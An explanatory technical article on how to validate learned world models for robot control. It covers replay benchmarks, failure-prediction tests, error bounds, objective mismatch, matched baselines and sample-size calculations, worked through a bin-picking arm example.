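# Validating learned world models in real use, and monitoring and bounding their errors

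## What a world model is and what has to be shown about it

A world model is a learned model that takes in recent observations and a proposed action by a robot, a vehicle or a computer program, and predicts the states or observations that will follow. Engineers use world models to compare possible actions before a machine carries one out, and to train or test control systems without running the real machine. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to an early design by Schmidhuber, who gave a controller an extra module that learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. The current wave of research dates from 2018, when Ha and Schmidhuber showed that an agent could learn to act by training entirely inside simulations that its own neural network generated.

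Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *World Models for Embodied Intelligence*, describe a world model that takes actions by a conditional probability. In simplified notation it is

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_H,\; r_1, \dots, r_H \mid h,\; a_1, \dots, a_H)$$

Here $h$ is the history so far (observations, past actions, the task), $a_1$ to $a_H$ are the proposed actions, $x_i$ is the predicted state after the $i$-th action, and $r_i$ is a task signal such as a reward. The state can consist of pixels, learned features, object positions or contact forces, so the definition leaves the architecture open. The general form also makes the proposed actions optional, but a model used to help choose between actions needs them. If one action is replaced with another, the model's prediction should change as the world would. In *World Model for Robot Learning*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) do not count a model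 that merely generates plausible future video as a world model.

Latent-state models compress each camera image into a list of numbers, the latent state, and predict the next list. *RoboJEPA* (2026), a recent family of these models, predicts how the features of a scene will change under a robot's actions and searches for the actions whose predicted features come closest to those of a goal image. Action-conditioned video models predict the camera frames themselves, so a person can see what went wrong, but they need far more computation. Neither kind readily yields an error in physical units. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From Generation to Simulation*, audited 163 papers that built world models and found only 6 with a run-time interface for querying an object's position or physical properties.

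Text-to-video generators such as OpenAI's discontinued Sora take a written prompt and have no input for a motor command. *OpenWorldLib* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, 2026) places them outside the core tasks of world models. Not everyone draws the boundary there, but a model used for control needs an action input, because without one it cannot compare two grasps. *World-in-World* (2025) scored video models by whether agents using them completed tasks, and found that controllability mattered more than visual quality.

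### A robot arm and a bin

Suppose a robot arm picks objects out of a bin. At each control step, the arm receives a camera image and makes a small movement. An episode is one complete attempt, from the first movement to success, failure or timeout, and lasts about 50 steps. The arm's policy is the rule that turns images into movements. The arm currently uses a direct policy, which maps the image to a movement without predicting the movement's effect, and it succeeds in 70% of episodes.

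The engineers now hope to reach 80% by adding a planner, a procedure that compares candidate actions by their predicted outcomes and picks one. The direct policy will propose several movements, a world model will predict the result of each, and the arm will carry out the most promising one.

The numbers are invented, but a gain of that size is plausible. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) let a world model choose among eight proposals from a direct policy on sixteen simulated manipulation tasks, and success rose from 65% to 77%. However, they also gave the planner intermediate target images from an expert's run of the same episode, which won't be available for a real bin.

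### Four uses and the evidence each needs

The bin-picking planner uses its world model to choose actions at run time. The evidence for this use is a comparison of the planner's task success with that of a matched baseline, a system that differs only in lacking the world model's contribution. *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) found an explicit comparison of this kind in only 11 of 160 benchmarks.

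Accuracy on ordinary movements is weak evidence here because a planner searches for the actions the model scores best, including actions that score well only because the model is wrong about them. This is called model exploitation. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) gives a clear example from a simulated door-opening task. The search chose a plan with a predicted cost of 0.79, and the model predicted that the door would open as wide as the goal required. When the simulator ran the plan, the door opened much less and the cost was 1.67. A different selection procedure chose a plan with a higher predicted cost of 1.01, but that plan succeeded, with a cost of 0.35 in the simulator.

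A world model can also supply imagined experience for training a policy. Yang (2026) argues in *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* that where real trials are slow, costly or dangerous, agents should do most of their learning inside the model and go to the real world mainly to collect data and check results. The model should then be judged by how well the finished policy does on the real arm and how many real episodes the training saved. Its speed at run time doesn't matter, because the policy can run without it. But the policy can exploit the model's errors throughout training. The distribution of tasks, which Yang includes in the world model, can also be wrong, and a policy trained on imagined bins with the wrong mix of objects will learn the wrong job.

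When a world model is used to test a policy before deployment, the policy's success rate inside the model has to agree with its real success rate. *ProWorld* (2026) compared the two for 12 pairs of policy and task and reports a correlation of 0.95, which is encouraging for ranking policies. The success rates themselves match less closely. The fitted line puts the generated success rate at 0.82 times the real one plus 10.53 points, so a policy that really succeeds in 20% of attempts would score about 27%. On the same line, the bin-picking arm's 70% and 80% would come out at about 68% and 76%, which preserves their order but shrinks the gain by nearly a fifth.

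In the remaining use, video prediction serves only to train a policy, so there is no prediction to inspect at run time. A world action model is a robot policy built on a video-prediction model and trained to output actions along with, or by way of, predicted futures. Learning to predict video may improve the policy's internal representation of the scene even if the robot never generates a future while it works. *Fast-WAM* (2026) tested this by keeping video prediction in training and skipping it at run time. The policy stayed competitive with versions that generated a future before acting, while removing the video training hurt performance much more. *Cosmos Policy* (2026) also found that training on future prediction helped. On the simulated RoboCasa tasks, a version without future-state supervision scored 44.4%, down from 62.5%. However, *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?* (2026)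 describes the need for run-time futures as contested and cites concurrent work in which they help when the surroundings change.

The right evidence for this last use is an ablation, which is a training run that leaves out the prediction task. An error bound on predictions is of little help because the deployed system doesn't make any.

### One step, many steps, and closing the loop

In one-step prediction, the model receives the real current state and one action, and predicts the next state. In a rollout, it uses each predicted state as the input to the next prediction. A rollout over a whole pick would contain about 50 predictions. Only the first starts from a real image, and errors generally grow along the way.

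Model predictive control limits the damage from a world model's errors by replanning after every action. The planner simulates each candidate sequence of actions for a few steps, carries out the first action of the best one, observes the real result and plans again. Alrasheed and colleagues found that replanning raised the success rate from 36% to 52% with thirty-step rollouts and from 23% to 30% with five-step rollouts.

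Developers most often use one-step error to choose between versions of a model, but it can stop being informative early. In *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, Cheung and He (2026) continued training a latent-state model on PushT, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a block to a target position. The first pass through the data cut one-step error by 32% and raised planning success from 90.0% to 94.4%. Four more passes cut the error by a further 11%, but success hardly changed. Across the fifteen versions saved from the end of the first pass onwards, the correlation between error and success was −0.010.

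An open-loop test scores predictions or replayed actions without letting them influence what happens next. For the arm, an engineer would give the model the movements from recorded picks and compare its predictions with the recorded images. In a closed-loop test, the system acts, observes the result and acts again, and the engineer counts the objects lifted. Open-loop tests are easy to run and repeat, but some other policy chose the recorded movements. Once the planner controls the arm, it will move it into positions the recordings do not contain. This is distribution shift, a difference between the situations met in use and those in the training or calibration data.

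### A demonstration and a working shift

A closed-loop test in a laboratory still leaves much untested. In a demonstration, engineers choose the objects, fix the lighting, refill the bin by hand and set no time limit for the arm. On a working shift, the bin holds whatever the previous process delivered and the next item is due on schedule. Someone may knock the camera stand, and a dropped jar stops the line until a person clears it. A setting is operationally relevant when it has the real equipment, users, workload, disturbances and time limits the system is meant to work under.

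A knocked camera can make a world model less accurate. *V-JEPA 2* (2025), which used a latent-state model to control real robot arms, reports that when the robot's base is out of view, the model cannot properly infer the direction of a commanded movement, and its predictions get worse.

The number of attempts also matters. The same work averaged each skill over 10 tasks, which is reasonable for a research comparison. But a fault that occurs in one pick in 200 has about a 95% chance of never appearing in ten attempts, and it would occur about five times in a shift of 1,000 picks.

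### From accurate predictions to contained errors

Someone who proposes to deploy the planner is making four claims, and each needs its own support:

1. The model's predictions are accurate.
2. The planner makes better decisions because of them.
3. Outcomes in use improve.
4. The developers know the errors that remain and have contained them.

Wang, Cheng and colleagues divide the early part of this chain similarly. They call a model plausible if it preserves the relevant structure of the scene, controllable if it also responds correctly to different actions, and actionable only if its predictions improve a measured outcome when the controller and computing budget stay the same.

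Accurate predictions don't guarantee good decisions. Alrasheed and colleagues replaced their learned model with the simulator, so that every prediction was exactly right, and had the planner look five steps ahead. The planner succeeded in 92% of episodes when the target was five steps away and 41% when it was twenty steps away. With the learned model, it succeeded in 40% at the longer distance, so almost none of the shortfall came from prediction error. The planner scored candidate plans by how close they came to the target, but a good pick often starts with a detour, such as moving the gripper around an object before closing it. A more accurate model would not fix this, because the planner would still look only five steps ahead, which is a tenth of the bin-picking arm's episode.

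Better decisions can still be useless if they take too long to make. The latent-state model in *V-JEPA 2* outperformed a Cosmos video model on every skill tested and took 16 seconds to choose each action, compared with 4 minutes for the video model. At that rate, a 50-step pick would still take more than 13 minutes. Later systems plan less often or use more hardware, but delays remain. *Cosmos Policy* pauses for 0.95 seconds to produce two seconds of movement when it acts directly, and for 4.9 seconds on eight processors when it searches. *World Action Planner* (2026) needs about 30 seconds for a global plan and two to three minutes for a local search, though it does not replan at every step.

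If failed and successful attempts take equally long, raising the bin-picking arm's success rate from 70% to 80% yields more objects per hour only when planning lengthens an attempt by less than a seventh. With pauses like those of *Cosmos Policy* and two seconds of movement per plan, the arm with the 80% success rate would deliver about half as many objects per hour as the old one.

Even if the planner is fast enough and the shift's output rises, the errors may still be unknown and uncontained, and no one would learn this from the average. In the PushT experiment, which used simulated blocks, Cheung and He report that overall success rose from 90.0% to 94.4% after extra training, but 8 of the 405 trials that had succeeded before now failed. On the arm, a rise of ten points could mean fifteen new successes and five new failures in every hundred picks, and all five failures could involve glass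 items.

Knowing the errors means knowing how large they are and under what conditions they occur. Containing them usually takes a runtime monitor and a fallback controller. The monitor checks during operation for signs that the predictions can no longer be trusted. When it raises an alarm, the fallback controller, which is simpler and better understood, takes over.

### Three kinds of bound

A claim about the size of a world model's errors can mean several things. Let $e$ be the distance between an object's predicted position and its actual position.

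An average bound limits the mean error, for instance $\mathbb{E}[e] \le 2$ mm. It is the easiest kind of bound to estimate, but it barely limits the error on any one pick. By Markov's inequality, if the mean is 2 mm, at most a fifth of predictions can be wrong by 10 mm or more. We can't tell from the average whether those predictions are all for heavy objects.

A high-probability bound on the error $e$ has the form $\Pr(e \le 6\text{ mm}) \ge 0.95$. Its coverage is the share of cases in which the true outcome falls inside the bound. Engineers can use conformal prediction to compute a bound with a stated coverage from the errors on a calibration set of held-out real episodes. In its basic form, the method assumes that new cases resemble the calibration cases, so distribution shift can void the guarantee. Coverage per control step also differs from coverage per pick. With 99% coverage per step,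 about 40% of 50-step picks would contain at least one miss if the misses were independent, and the guarantee alone permits up to half.

A worst-case bound is a value that $e$ never exceeds for any state and action in a stated set. Data alone cannot establish it, because the worst case may be missing from the data. It also requires an assumption about the world, typically a limit on how much a small change in the action can change the outcome. In grasping, moving a fingertip by a millimetre may make the object slip instead of lifting, so a valid worst-case bound is often too loose to be useful. A tight bound is much easier to defend for slow movement through empty space, and it may be enough to keep the arm away from a person's hands, whereas an average error of 2 mm would not be.

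## Checking predictions against recorded reality

The easiest way to check a world model is an open-loop test, which replays real actions through the model. For the bin-picking arm, this takes no new robot time because the engineers can use recordings of the arm running the direct policy. If a jar left the bin in reality but the model predicts that it stays, the model is wrong about that pick.

Most of each image shows the bin and the table, which hardly move, so a model can have a low average pixel error and still get the jar wrong. The arm's position is also fairly easy to predict, since the commanded movements nearly determine it. A useful replay test therefore scores the predicted outcome of each attempt separately from the predicted images.

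### Replaying 335 real episodes

*WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a public test of this kind, built from 335 real episodes of picking fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers. Of these, 160 come from the AgiBot G2 and 75 from the YAM, both two-armed robots, and 100 come from human hands. In 275 episodes, a person did the task by hand or by remote control. These episodes last about two minutes and contain several attempts each, about 40% of which fail. In the other 60, a trained policy controlled the G2, with the hesitations and corrections that policies produce.

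Annotators split each episode into attempts and marked the frame that shows each outcome. GPT-5.5 then wrote short statements about that frame, for instance that the banana is on the table. Each world model received the opening observation and the whole sequence of recorded actions, and generated the rest of the episode without seeing another real image. Duan and colleagues scored the result in four ways:

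- Physical outcome: GPT-5.5 looks at the predicted frame and marks each statement true or false.
- Spatial alignment: software measures how far the predicted arm and objects lie from their real positions. A typical offset of 30 pixels or less costs nothing, and 150 pixels or more scores zero.
- Local image quality: the pixels around the arm and the objects are compared with the recording, and the background is ignored.
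- Agreement across cameras: the arm has to be in the right place in all three views. Only models that generate several views get this score.

They tested seven models, five of them on the robots. Before testing a model on a robot, they trained it further on data from that robot. The table gives scores out of 100, and "overall" is the mean of outcome, alignment and local image quality.

| Model | G2 overall, first 30 s | G2 overall, full episode | G2 outcome, full episode | YAM outcome, full episode |
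|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 73.86 | 63.33 | 60.26 | 49.37 |
| IRASim | 49.20 | 35.04 | 42.06 | 53.39 |
| Ctrl-World | 49.59 | 30.40 | 38.31 | 39.03 |
| DreamDojo | 50.56 | 27.08 | 37.97 | 48.15 |
| Cosmos 3 | 53.99 | 26.60 | 33.43 | 62.85 |

Every model gets worse over a long rollout, and a good early score doesn't predict a good full-episode score. Cosmos 3 is second over the first 30 seconds and last over the full episode. The full-episode score includes those 30 seconds, so it overstates the quality of the later predictions. If every second counted equally, Cosmos 3 would average only about 17 after the first 30 seconds. The 30-second score matters more for the bin-picking planner, which looks a few steps ahead and then takes a new image. The full-episode score matters more for engineers who want to run whole episodes inside the model.

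The models also predict the arm much better than the things it touches. On the G2, Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 for aligning the arm and 45.4 for aligning the objects, and IRASim scored 78.8 and 29.1. In one episode, the predicted arm followed the real one closely, but the real robot closed a drawer that stayed open in the prediction.

Because of this gap, two reasonable measures can rank the same models differently. On actions generated by a policy, IRASim scored 62.2 for physical outcome and GE-Sim scored 57.0. The 95% intervals overlap (roughly 55 to 69 and 50 to 64), so the data don't show that IRASim is better at outcomes. GE-Sim scored much higher on spatial alignment, 78.7 against 51.6. An engineer choosing between grasps would care most about the outcome score, while one checking for collisions would care more about alignment.

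An outcome score of 60 doesn't mean that the model got 60% of attempts right, because the statements also cover objects that nobody touched. A model that predicts no change at all would still earn some credit, and the published results include no such baseline. The automatic judge may also be lenient. In 40 cases, Duan and colleagues replaced the correct frame with an earlier one that contradicted the statement, which should have reduced the outcome score to about zero, but it fell by only 67.9%. The comparisons between models are better supported. When 119 people chose between pairs of predictions, they agreed with the four measures 88% to 93% of the time.

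The benchmark's authors also have ties to some of the models. Most work at AgiBot or NVIDIA (the maker of Cosmos 3), and the benchmark shares authors with GE-Sim 2.0 and DreamDojo. GE-Sim was also trained on data from the AgiBot G1, a robot similar to the G2. Its overall lead over the runner-up shrinks from about 20 points on the G2 to under 7 on YAM, where Cosmos 3 clearly beats it on physical outcome. GE-Sim's advantage on the G2 seems to come from this training rather than favouritism, since DreamDojo and Cosmos 3 rank lowest there despite their own ties to the authors, and anyone can rerun the test with the public data and code.

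### Why models invent successful grasps

In one of the fruit-picking episodes, the real gripper closes on nothing, but the model predicts that it holds the fruit. *MiraBench* (2026) describes a similar case in which a robot fails to lift a milk carton and the model predicts a successful lift. The paper attributes the error to training on mostly successful manipulation, which led the model to generate the usual outcome.

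Robot datasets consist largely of successes, as *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) notes. This matters because, as Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) explain in *World Models Dream of Success*, a model can fit data that contain only one action for each situation without learning what a different action would have done. Suppose that in the recordings, the gripper lifts a jar every time it closes near one. A model that ignores the exact position of the fingers then makes no errors in training, but it still predicts a lift when a planner proposes a grasp that is a centimetre off.

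Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Happy Path*, tested five pretrained models on simulated grasps, many of them misaligned or mistimed, and compared the models with a baseline that copies the first frame. The best model's error in object motion was only 10.4% lower than the baseline's, and two models did worse than the baseline. The team then trained models further on simulated interactions, nearly half of them from failed attempts, and added two extra training signals. This cut the error of one Cosmos 3 model by 28.2% but raised DreamDojo's object error by about a fifth.

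A test set needs failures for the same reason. In a hundred recorded picks, the bin-picking arm succeeds about 70 times. A model that always predicts success would be right on about 70% of these picks, and on 100% if someone had deleted the failures. The engineers should therefore report both how many real failures the model predicts as failures and how many real successes it predicts as successes.

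Results from Xu and colleagues show why both figures are necessary. On 484 failed attempts in LIBERO-Goal, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, a model trained on the official data rated 80% as successes. Adding failures to the training data lowered this to 38% on average over four training runs. On 30 failed attempts by a physical arm, the share fell from 90% to 33%. On a different set of tasks, LIBERO-10, a retrained model rated only 2.5% of failures as successes, but it also rated 99.4% of successes as failures.

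*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) looks for the most informative failures, those that nearly succeeded, using a closed-loop test in which policies act on images from a world model. Earlier benchmarks such as WMBench concentrate on whether predicted and actual success rates agree. *WorldFailBench* also includes 60 pairs of similar simulated scenes between which a policy's success rate changed by at least 30 points. Across seven world models, 95.2% of the predicted changes were too small. In one pair, turning a bottle by a further 20 degrees cut a policy's success rate in the original simulator from 100% to 0%. Two models predicted a fall of 20 points, one predicted no change and four predicted an improvement. Chance doesn't explain these errors, because repeat runs in the original simulator reproduced the changes almost exactly.

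The models also predicted failures at the wrong stage. In a block-sorting task, one policy failed at grasping the small block in 66% of real episodes and at placing a block in 16%. In DreamDojo's predictions, these rates were 6% and 46%. An engineer who trusted the model would have worked on placing, even though grasping failed more often.

When there is no recording to compare with, for instance because the arm never carried out the action, engineers can check only whether the prediction is physically plausible. *RoboProbe* (Yang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tests generated videos for five faults: objects that move before anything touches them, objects that appear or vanish, objects that pass through solid surfaces, robot links that bend, and rigid objects that change shape. Human annotators labelled 761 videos from five generators. The fault rate, averaged over the five faults, ranged from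 28% for Cosmos3 Nano to 66% for Wan2.2.

The automatic checks ranked the generators in the same order as the annotators did, but each check flagged between 8% and 18% of real videos. If these false alarms were independent, about half of real videos would fail at least one check. A plausibility check can give grounds to reject a prediction but can't confirm one, because a predicted video can show a clean lift that never happened without breaking any physical law.

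### Rankings that do not carry over

The top model on a public leaderboard may not be the best one for a different robot or task. *WFM-Eval* (Khose, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scored five video generators on how often objects appeared, vanished, drifted or jumped in generated robot videos. On 92 clips of a humanoid robot, NVIDIA's Cosmos Predict2 came first and HunyuanVideo third. On 210 clips of AgiBot kitchen tasks, HunyuanVideo came first and Cosmos Predict2 last. One author works at NVIDIA, but the results don't favor the company's model.

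These generators worked from a written instruction, so the finding doesn't directly cover models that take motor commands, but the table above shows the same pattern with recorded actions. On physical outcome over full episodes, Cosmos 3 is last of five on the G2 and first on YAM. Part of the reason may be that the YAM training data came from different scenes. But the engineers with the bin will also have a camera, a gripper and objects that no benchmark contains, so they will learn more from a few hundred of their own recordings than from a leaderboard.

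### When the less accurate model chooses better

A model that predicts the engineers' recordings less accurately than another could still be better for planning.

*Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gave the problem its name. Developers train the model to make the observed data as likely as possible, without regard to reward, and then use it to choose actions that earn a high reward. Fitting the data better doesn't necessarily lead to better actions. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the example of a model with limited capacity that learns to predict the background but not small moving objects, because the background covers more pixels. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey by Wei, Lambert and colleagues, reports that researchers have often found no correlation between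 a model's accuracy and the quality of the actions chosen with it.

A choice between two grasps shows how this can happen. Grasp A really succeeds 80% of the time and grasp B 60%.

| | Grasp A | Grasp B | Average error | Choice | Real success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 80% | 60% | | | |
| Model 1 | 68% | 72% | 12 points | B | 60% |
| Model 2 | 50% | 30% | 30 points | A | 80% |

Model 2 is much less accurate and makes the better choice. Let $q_A$ and $q_B$ be the real success rates, and $\varepsilon_A$ and $\varepsilon_B$ the model's errors. The planner picks A when

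$$(q_A - q_B) + (\varepsilon_A - \varepsilon_B) > 0$$

An error that affects both grasps equally doesn't change which one the arm chooses. The choice can change only if the errors differ by enough to outweigh the real difference between the grasps. Model 2's predictions are 30 points too low for both grasps, so the error does no harm here. It would do harm if the arm had to call a person whenever the predicted chance of success fell below 60%, because the arm would call for help with a grasp that works 80% of the time.

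Grimm (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, makes a related idea precise. Let $v(s)$ be some estimate of how good it is to be in state $s$, such as the chance of eventually lifting the object. For a policy $\pi$, the Bellman update replaces this estimate with the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state:

$$(\mathcal{T}_\pi v)(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\, r + \gamma\, v(s') \mid s \,\right]$$

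Here $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. A model is value equivalent to the real environment, for a set of policies and a set of functions $v$, if it produces the same update as the environment for every pair of policy and function. It can be wrong about everything else. A model of the bin could get every label and shadow wrong and still be value equivalent if the expected chance of a lift after each movement is right.

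This allows simpler models, and Grimm argues that it helps explain the success of systems such as MuZero, a program that plans with a learned model. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) also notes that such models can ignore anything irrelevant to the task. But the equivalence holds only for the chosen policies and functions. If the engineers later decide that breaking a glass jar is worse than dropping a tin, $v$ changes, and a model that never learned to tell glass from tin may no longer be good enough. A planner that searches widely can also try policies outside the set for which the model was right.

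### Testing the decision instead of the picture

An ordinary recording contains only one action for each situation, so it can't show whether a model would have chosen correctly between two actions. *WorldModelGym*, a benchmark from the AI company Reka, has had two designs meant to test that choice more directly.

The original design used a coupled rollout, in which a trained policy does the task twice. The first time, it acts normally and earns an average return $R_1$. The second time, it receives only the images that the world model predicts. Each action goes to both the real environment and the model, and the model's next prediction becomes the policy's next input. At fixed intervals, the model receives the real observations up to that point so that it can correct its predictions. The return earned in the real environment during this second run is $R_2$, and the score is $R_2/R_1$, the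 share of performance the policy keeps. The "real" environments are video games and simulated control tasks.

If the bin-picking arm's direct policy had a success rate that fell from 70% to 49% when it saw only predictions, the score would be 0.7. A wrongly predicted shadow wouldn't lower the score if the policy ignores shadows, but a jar predicted three centimetres too far to the left could, because the gripper would close on air. The policy has to be competent, because one that acts at random does equally well whatever it sees. It also stays fixed, so it can't learn to avoid situations in which the model is wrong. But unlike a planner, a fixed policy doesn't search for actions that the model overrates, so a high score is little evidence of how far a planner would exploit the model's errors.

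In the later version, Reka dropped the coupled rollout and gives the model a choice. From one starting state, the model predicts the total reward of five action sequences, four of them similar and one random, and a fixed rule picks the sequence with the highest prediction. Reka has already run all five, so the real results are known. The score is the normalised regret:

$$\text{regret} = \frac{\text{best real return} - \text{real return of the chosen sequence}}{\text{best real return} - \text{worst real return}}$$

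In an example where a simulated arm presses a button, the five sequences actually earn 620, 272, 265, 211 and 33. A model that picks the second-best sequence has a regret of (620 − 272)/(620 − 33), or about 0.59.

Reka also reports how far the predicted rewards are from the real ones, to expose models that choose well by coincidence. This is useful, but a model that predicts rewards wrongly may still choose well, and not by coincidence. Model 2 in the example above would choose correctly whenever its errors were equal. Reka acknowledges that the new test is open-loop and doesn't capture long-run behaviour in use. The test also requires a model that predicts reward, which the coupled rollout did not.

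The engineers could build a small version of this test for the bin by setting up the same layout several times and trying a different grasp each time. This would take robot time, but far less than a full trial.

### A checklist for replay tests

A replay test is best at finding reasons to reject a model. The engineers can stop and fix the model, or choose another, if any of these is true on their own recordings:

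- It predicts the motion of objects no better than a copy of the first image does.
- Its prediction barely changes when they replace the recorded movements with different ones.
- It predicts a lift for most failed picks, or a failure for most successful ones.
- Over the number of steps that the planner will look ahead, its position error is larger than the margin between a grasp that holds and one that misses.
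- It does much worse on some class of objects that the bin will contain, such as glass or soft packaging.

A model that passes all five may still fail in use. Replay cannot establish:

- that the model is right about movements the direct policy never tried, including those that a planner will pick because the model overrates them;
- that the model ranks several possible grasps correctly, unless someone has tried them from the same starting layout;
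- that the planner will choose an action in time;
- that the arm will lift more objects with the planner than without it.

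## Designing a trial that isolates the world model's contribution

If their model passes the replay tests, the engineers will next run a closed-loop trial on the real arm. They hope the planner will raise the success rate from 70% to 80%. Before the first pick, they need to decide what result would count as an improvement, what to compare the planner with and how many picks to run.

### Turning "it helps" into a claim

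"The world model helps" is too vague to test. A testable version names the task, the conditions, the outcomes, the comparison and the smallest gain worth having:

*On the working line, with its usual mix of objects and time limits, the arm succeeds in at least 5 percentage points more picks with the world model than with a matched baseline, and it doesn't break more objects or need more human help.*

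The 5-point threshold accounts for the time spent planning. If planning makes each attempt 7% longer, the arm's success rate has to rise from 70% to about 75% for it to deliver as many objects per hour as before. The threshold could be lower if every failed pick also took up a person's time.

The trial needs a written definition of success. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) report that three of them watched a robot pour ice into a sink and then tip the cup over while putting it down. Two called this a failure and one a success. The paper recommends that the behaviour's designer write the criteria beforehand and that someone else do the scoring. For the bin, the definition should specify whether a jar that lands on its side counts as a success and whether the arm may try twice.

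The success rate can also hide important differences. Kress-Gazit and colleagues compared two policies that placed an energy bar on a tray, with 13 and 14 successes in 20 attempts. The first policy mostly failed by missing or dropping the bar. The second picked it up every time, and its failures all came from not putting it on the tray. If the bar were a glass jar, the first policy would be much more expensive to run. So the engineers should record three more outcomes:

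- throughput, in objects delivered per hour, including planning pauses and stoppages;
- human interventions, under a written rule for when a person may step in, with every rescued pick counted as a failure;
- damage, meaning broken objects and collisions.

The trial's designers should choose one main outcome in advance. If they tested four independent outcomes at the 5% level, a planner that had no effect would have about a 19% chance of appearing to affect at least one.

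### A matched baseline for each use

Direct policies and world action models differ in more than prediction. In *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a typical direct policy builds on a network that has learned from images and text rather than video, and it trains only on actions. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) separates three choices that get confounded in a comparison of the two kinds of policy: which pretrained network the policy starts from, whether it trains to predict the future, and whether it keeps its prediction components at run time. If the world action model performs better, the reason could be any of these choices, or it could be more robot data, a faster computer or more time per decision.

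Comparing the new bin-picking planner with the old direct policy is enough to decide whether to install the planner. But that comparison can't show that the planner's predictions are responsible for any improvement, because the planner also has several proposed movements to choose from. A second baseline should choose among the same proposals using a scorer, a network that rates each movement from the current image without predicting what will happen. The scorer should be about as large as the world model, start from the same pretrained network and train on the same recordings, including the failures. If it chooses as well as the planner, the arm doesn't need the world model.

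Both systems should work to the same deadline. It is fairer to let the baseline use that time to run a larger network or attempt a second grasp than to make it wait while the planner computes. Waiting would hide the planner's main disadvantage, which is its computing time.

Some architectures allow an even closer match. *GlanceWAM* (2026) describes a policy that receives a predicted future frame as an extra input when it chooses actions. The rest of the network cannot read that frame, so the network's internal features are the same as with ordinary video training. Any gain must then come from the extra input. *Fast-WAM* also compares variants to isolate one source of a gain at a time.

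When a world model supplies imagined experience, the baseline is the same policy trained without it on the same real episodes, including those used to train the world model. If engineers record 2,000 picks for the model and 500 for the policy, the baseline policy should get all 2,500. It should also get as many training updates as the policy trained with the world model, since longer training may help by itself. Repeating the comparison with different amounts of real data would show how many real picks the imagined ones replace.

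When engineers use a world model to test policies, the baseline is another way to estimate the real success rate, such as a physics simulator or a short real trial. Suppose the model's estimates are typically wrong by 4 percentage points. For a policy that succeeds in 70% of picks, about 130 real picks would give an equally good estimate. The model is worth using only if it costs less per policy than those 130 picks, counting the cost of checking the model.

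If video prediction is used only to train the policy, the baseline is the same network trained without it, from the same starting weights and on the same data. *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (2026) follows this design, adding different prediction tasks to one policy while keeping its input encoding and action settings unchanged.

*GroundingPI* (2026) compares different pretrained networks instead. It replaces each model's own control module with the same action network and removes shortcuts that could carry instructions directly to that network. This matches the control architecture and computing schedule, but the pretrained networks learned from different data, so a difference in their results can't be attributed to prediction alone. A model may also work better with the control module its developers designed for it.

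### What existing benchmarks compare

Few public benchmarks make any of these comparisons. Of the 160 that Jena and colleagues catalogued, 138 accept any policy and don't distinguish between model families, 11 make a partial comparison, and 11 make an explicit one. The score is closed-loop task success in 113 benchmarks and open-loop prediction quality in 43. Only four carry a prediction into executed action, and none of them reports a comparison with a direct policy for each capability.

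Even the figure of 11 may be too high. Under the survey's definition, an explicit comparison requires a benchmark to run both a direct policy and a world-model policy, but five of the seven examples that Jena and colleagues discuss are open-loop tests. One of them, BIB, tests whether a model can infer an agent's goals from its behaviour, which is very different from a robot trial.

The survey proposes four measures for future benchmarks:

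1. The advantage-of-prediction curve is the gain in closed-loop success over a matched direct policy, reported separately for each capability.
2. Counterfactual accuracy is task success in episodes that require reasoning about hidden objects or about what would happen under different conditions.
3. The prediction-to-action fidelity gap is the difference between a model's open-loop prediction quality and its closed-loop task success.
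4. Per-capability contrast coverage is the share of capabilities for which a benchmark compares the two kinds of policy directly.

The first measure is closest to what the engineers need. They could report the gain separately for objects in plain view and for objects buried under others, where prediction should matter more. The buried objects would also provide a version of the second measure. The third is harder to interpret because it subtracts a success rate from a different kind of score, so its size depends on how the benchmark scales prediction quality. The fourth describes a benchmark's coverage and can't show whether any robot works better. Jena and colleagues propose all four but have not yet measured them.

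The benchmark survey concludes that existing benchmarks cannot show whether world models make robots better. A single well-matched experiment can still answer that question for one robot and task, and it doesn't need to be a benchmark.

### How many picks

Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the true success rates of the baseline and the planner. The number of picks that each system needs is approximately

$$n \approx \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

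For a two-sided test at the 5% level, $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96. For 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, $z_\beta$ is 0.84. With success rates of 70% and 80%, this gives 7.85 × 0.37 / 0.01, or about 290 picks per system. The number rises quickly as the gain shrinks:

| True success rates | Picks per system |
|---|---|
| 70% and 90% | about 60 |
| 70% and 80% | about 290 |
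| 70% and 75% | about 1,250 |

Most robot trials are much smaller. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock et al., 2025) gives 10 to 60 trials per setting as typical. If the engineers ran 50 picks with each system and saw success rates of 70% and 80%, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −7 to +27 points. The planner could be making the arm worse or eliminating nearly all failures. A trial of this size has only about a 21% chance of detecting a true 10-point gain. The observed difference must also be about 17 points to reach significance, so small trials that find a significant gain tend to exaggerate it.

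Even with 290 picks per system, the trial would test only whether the gain is greater than zero. An observed gain of 10 points would have an interval from 3 to 17, which includes the 5 points needed to break even. To show with 80% power that a true 10-point gain exceeds 5 points, the engineers would need about 1,160 picks per system.

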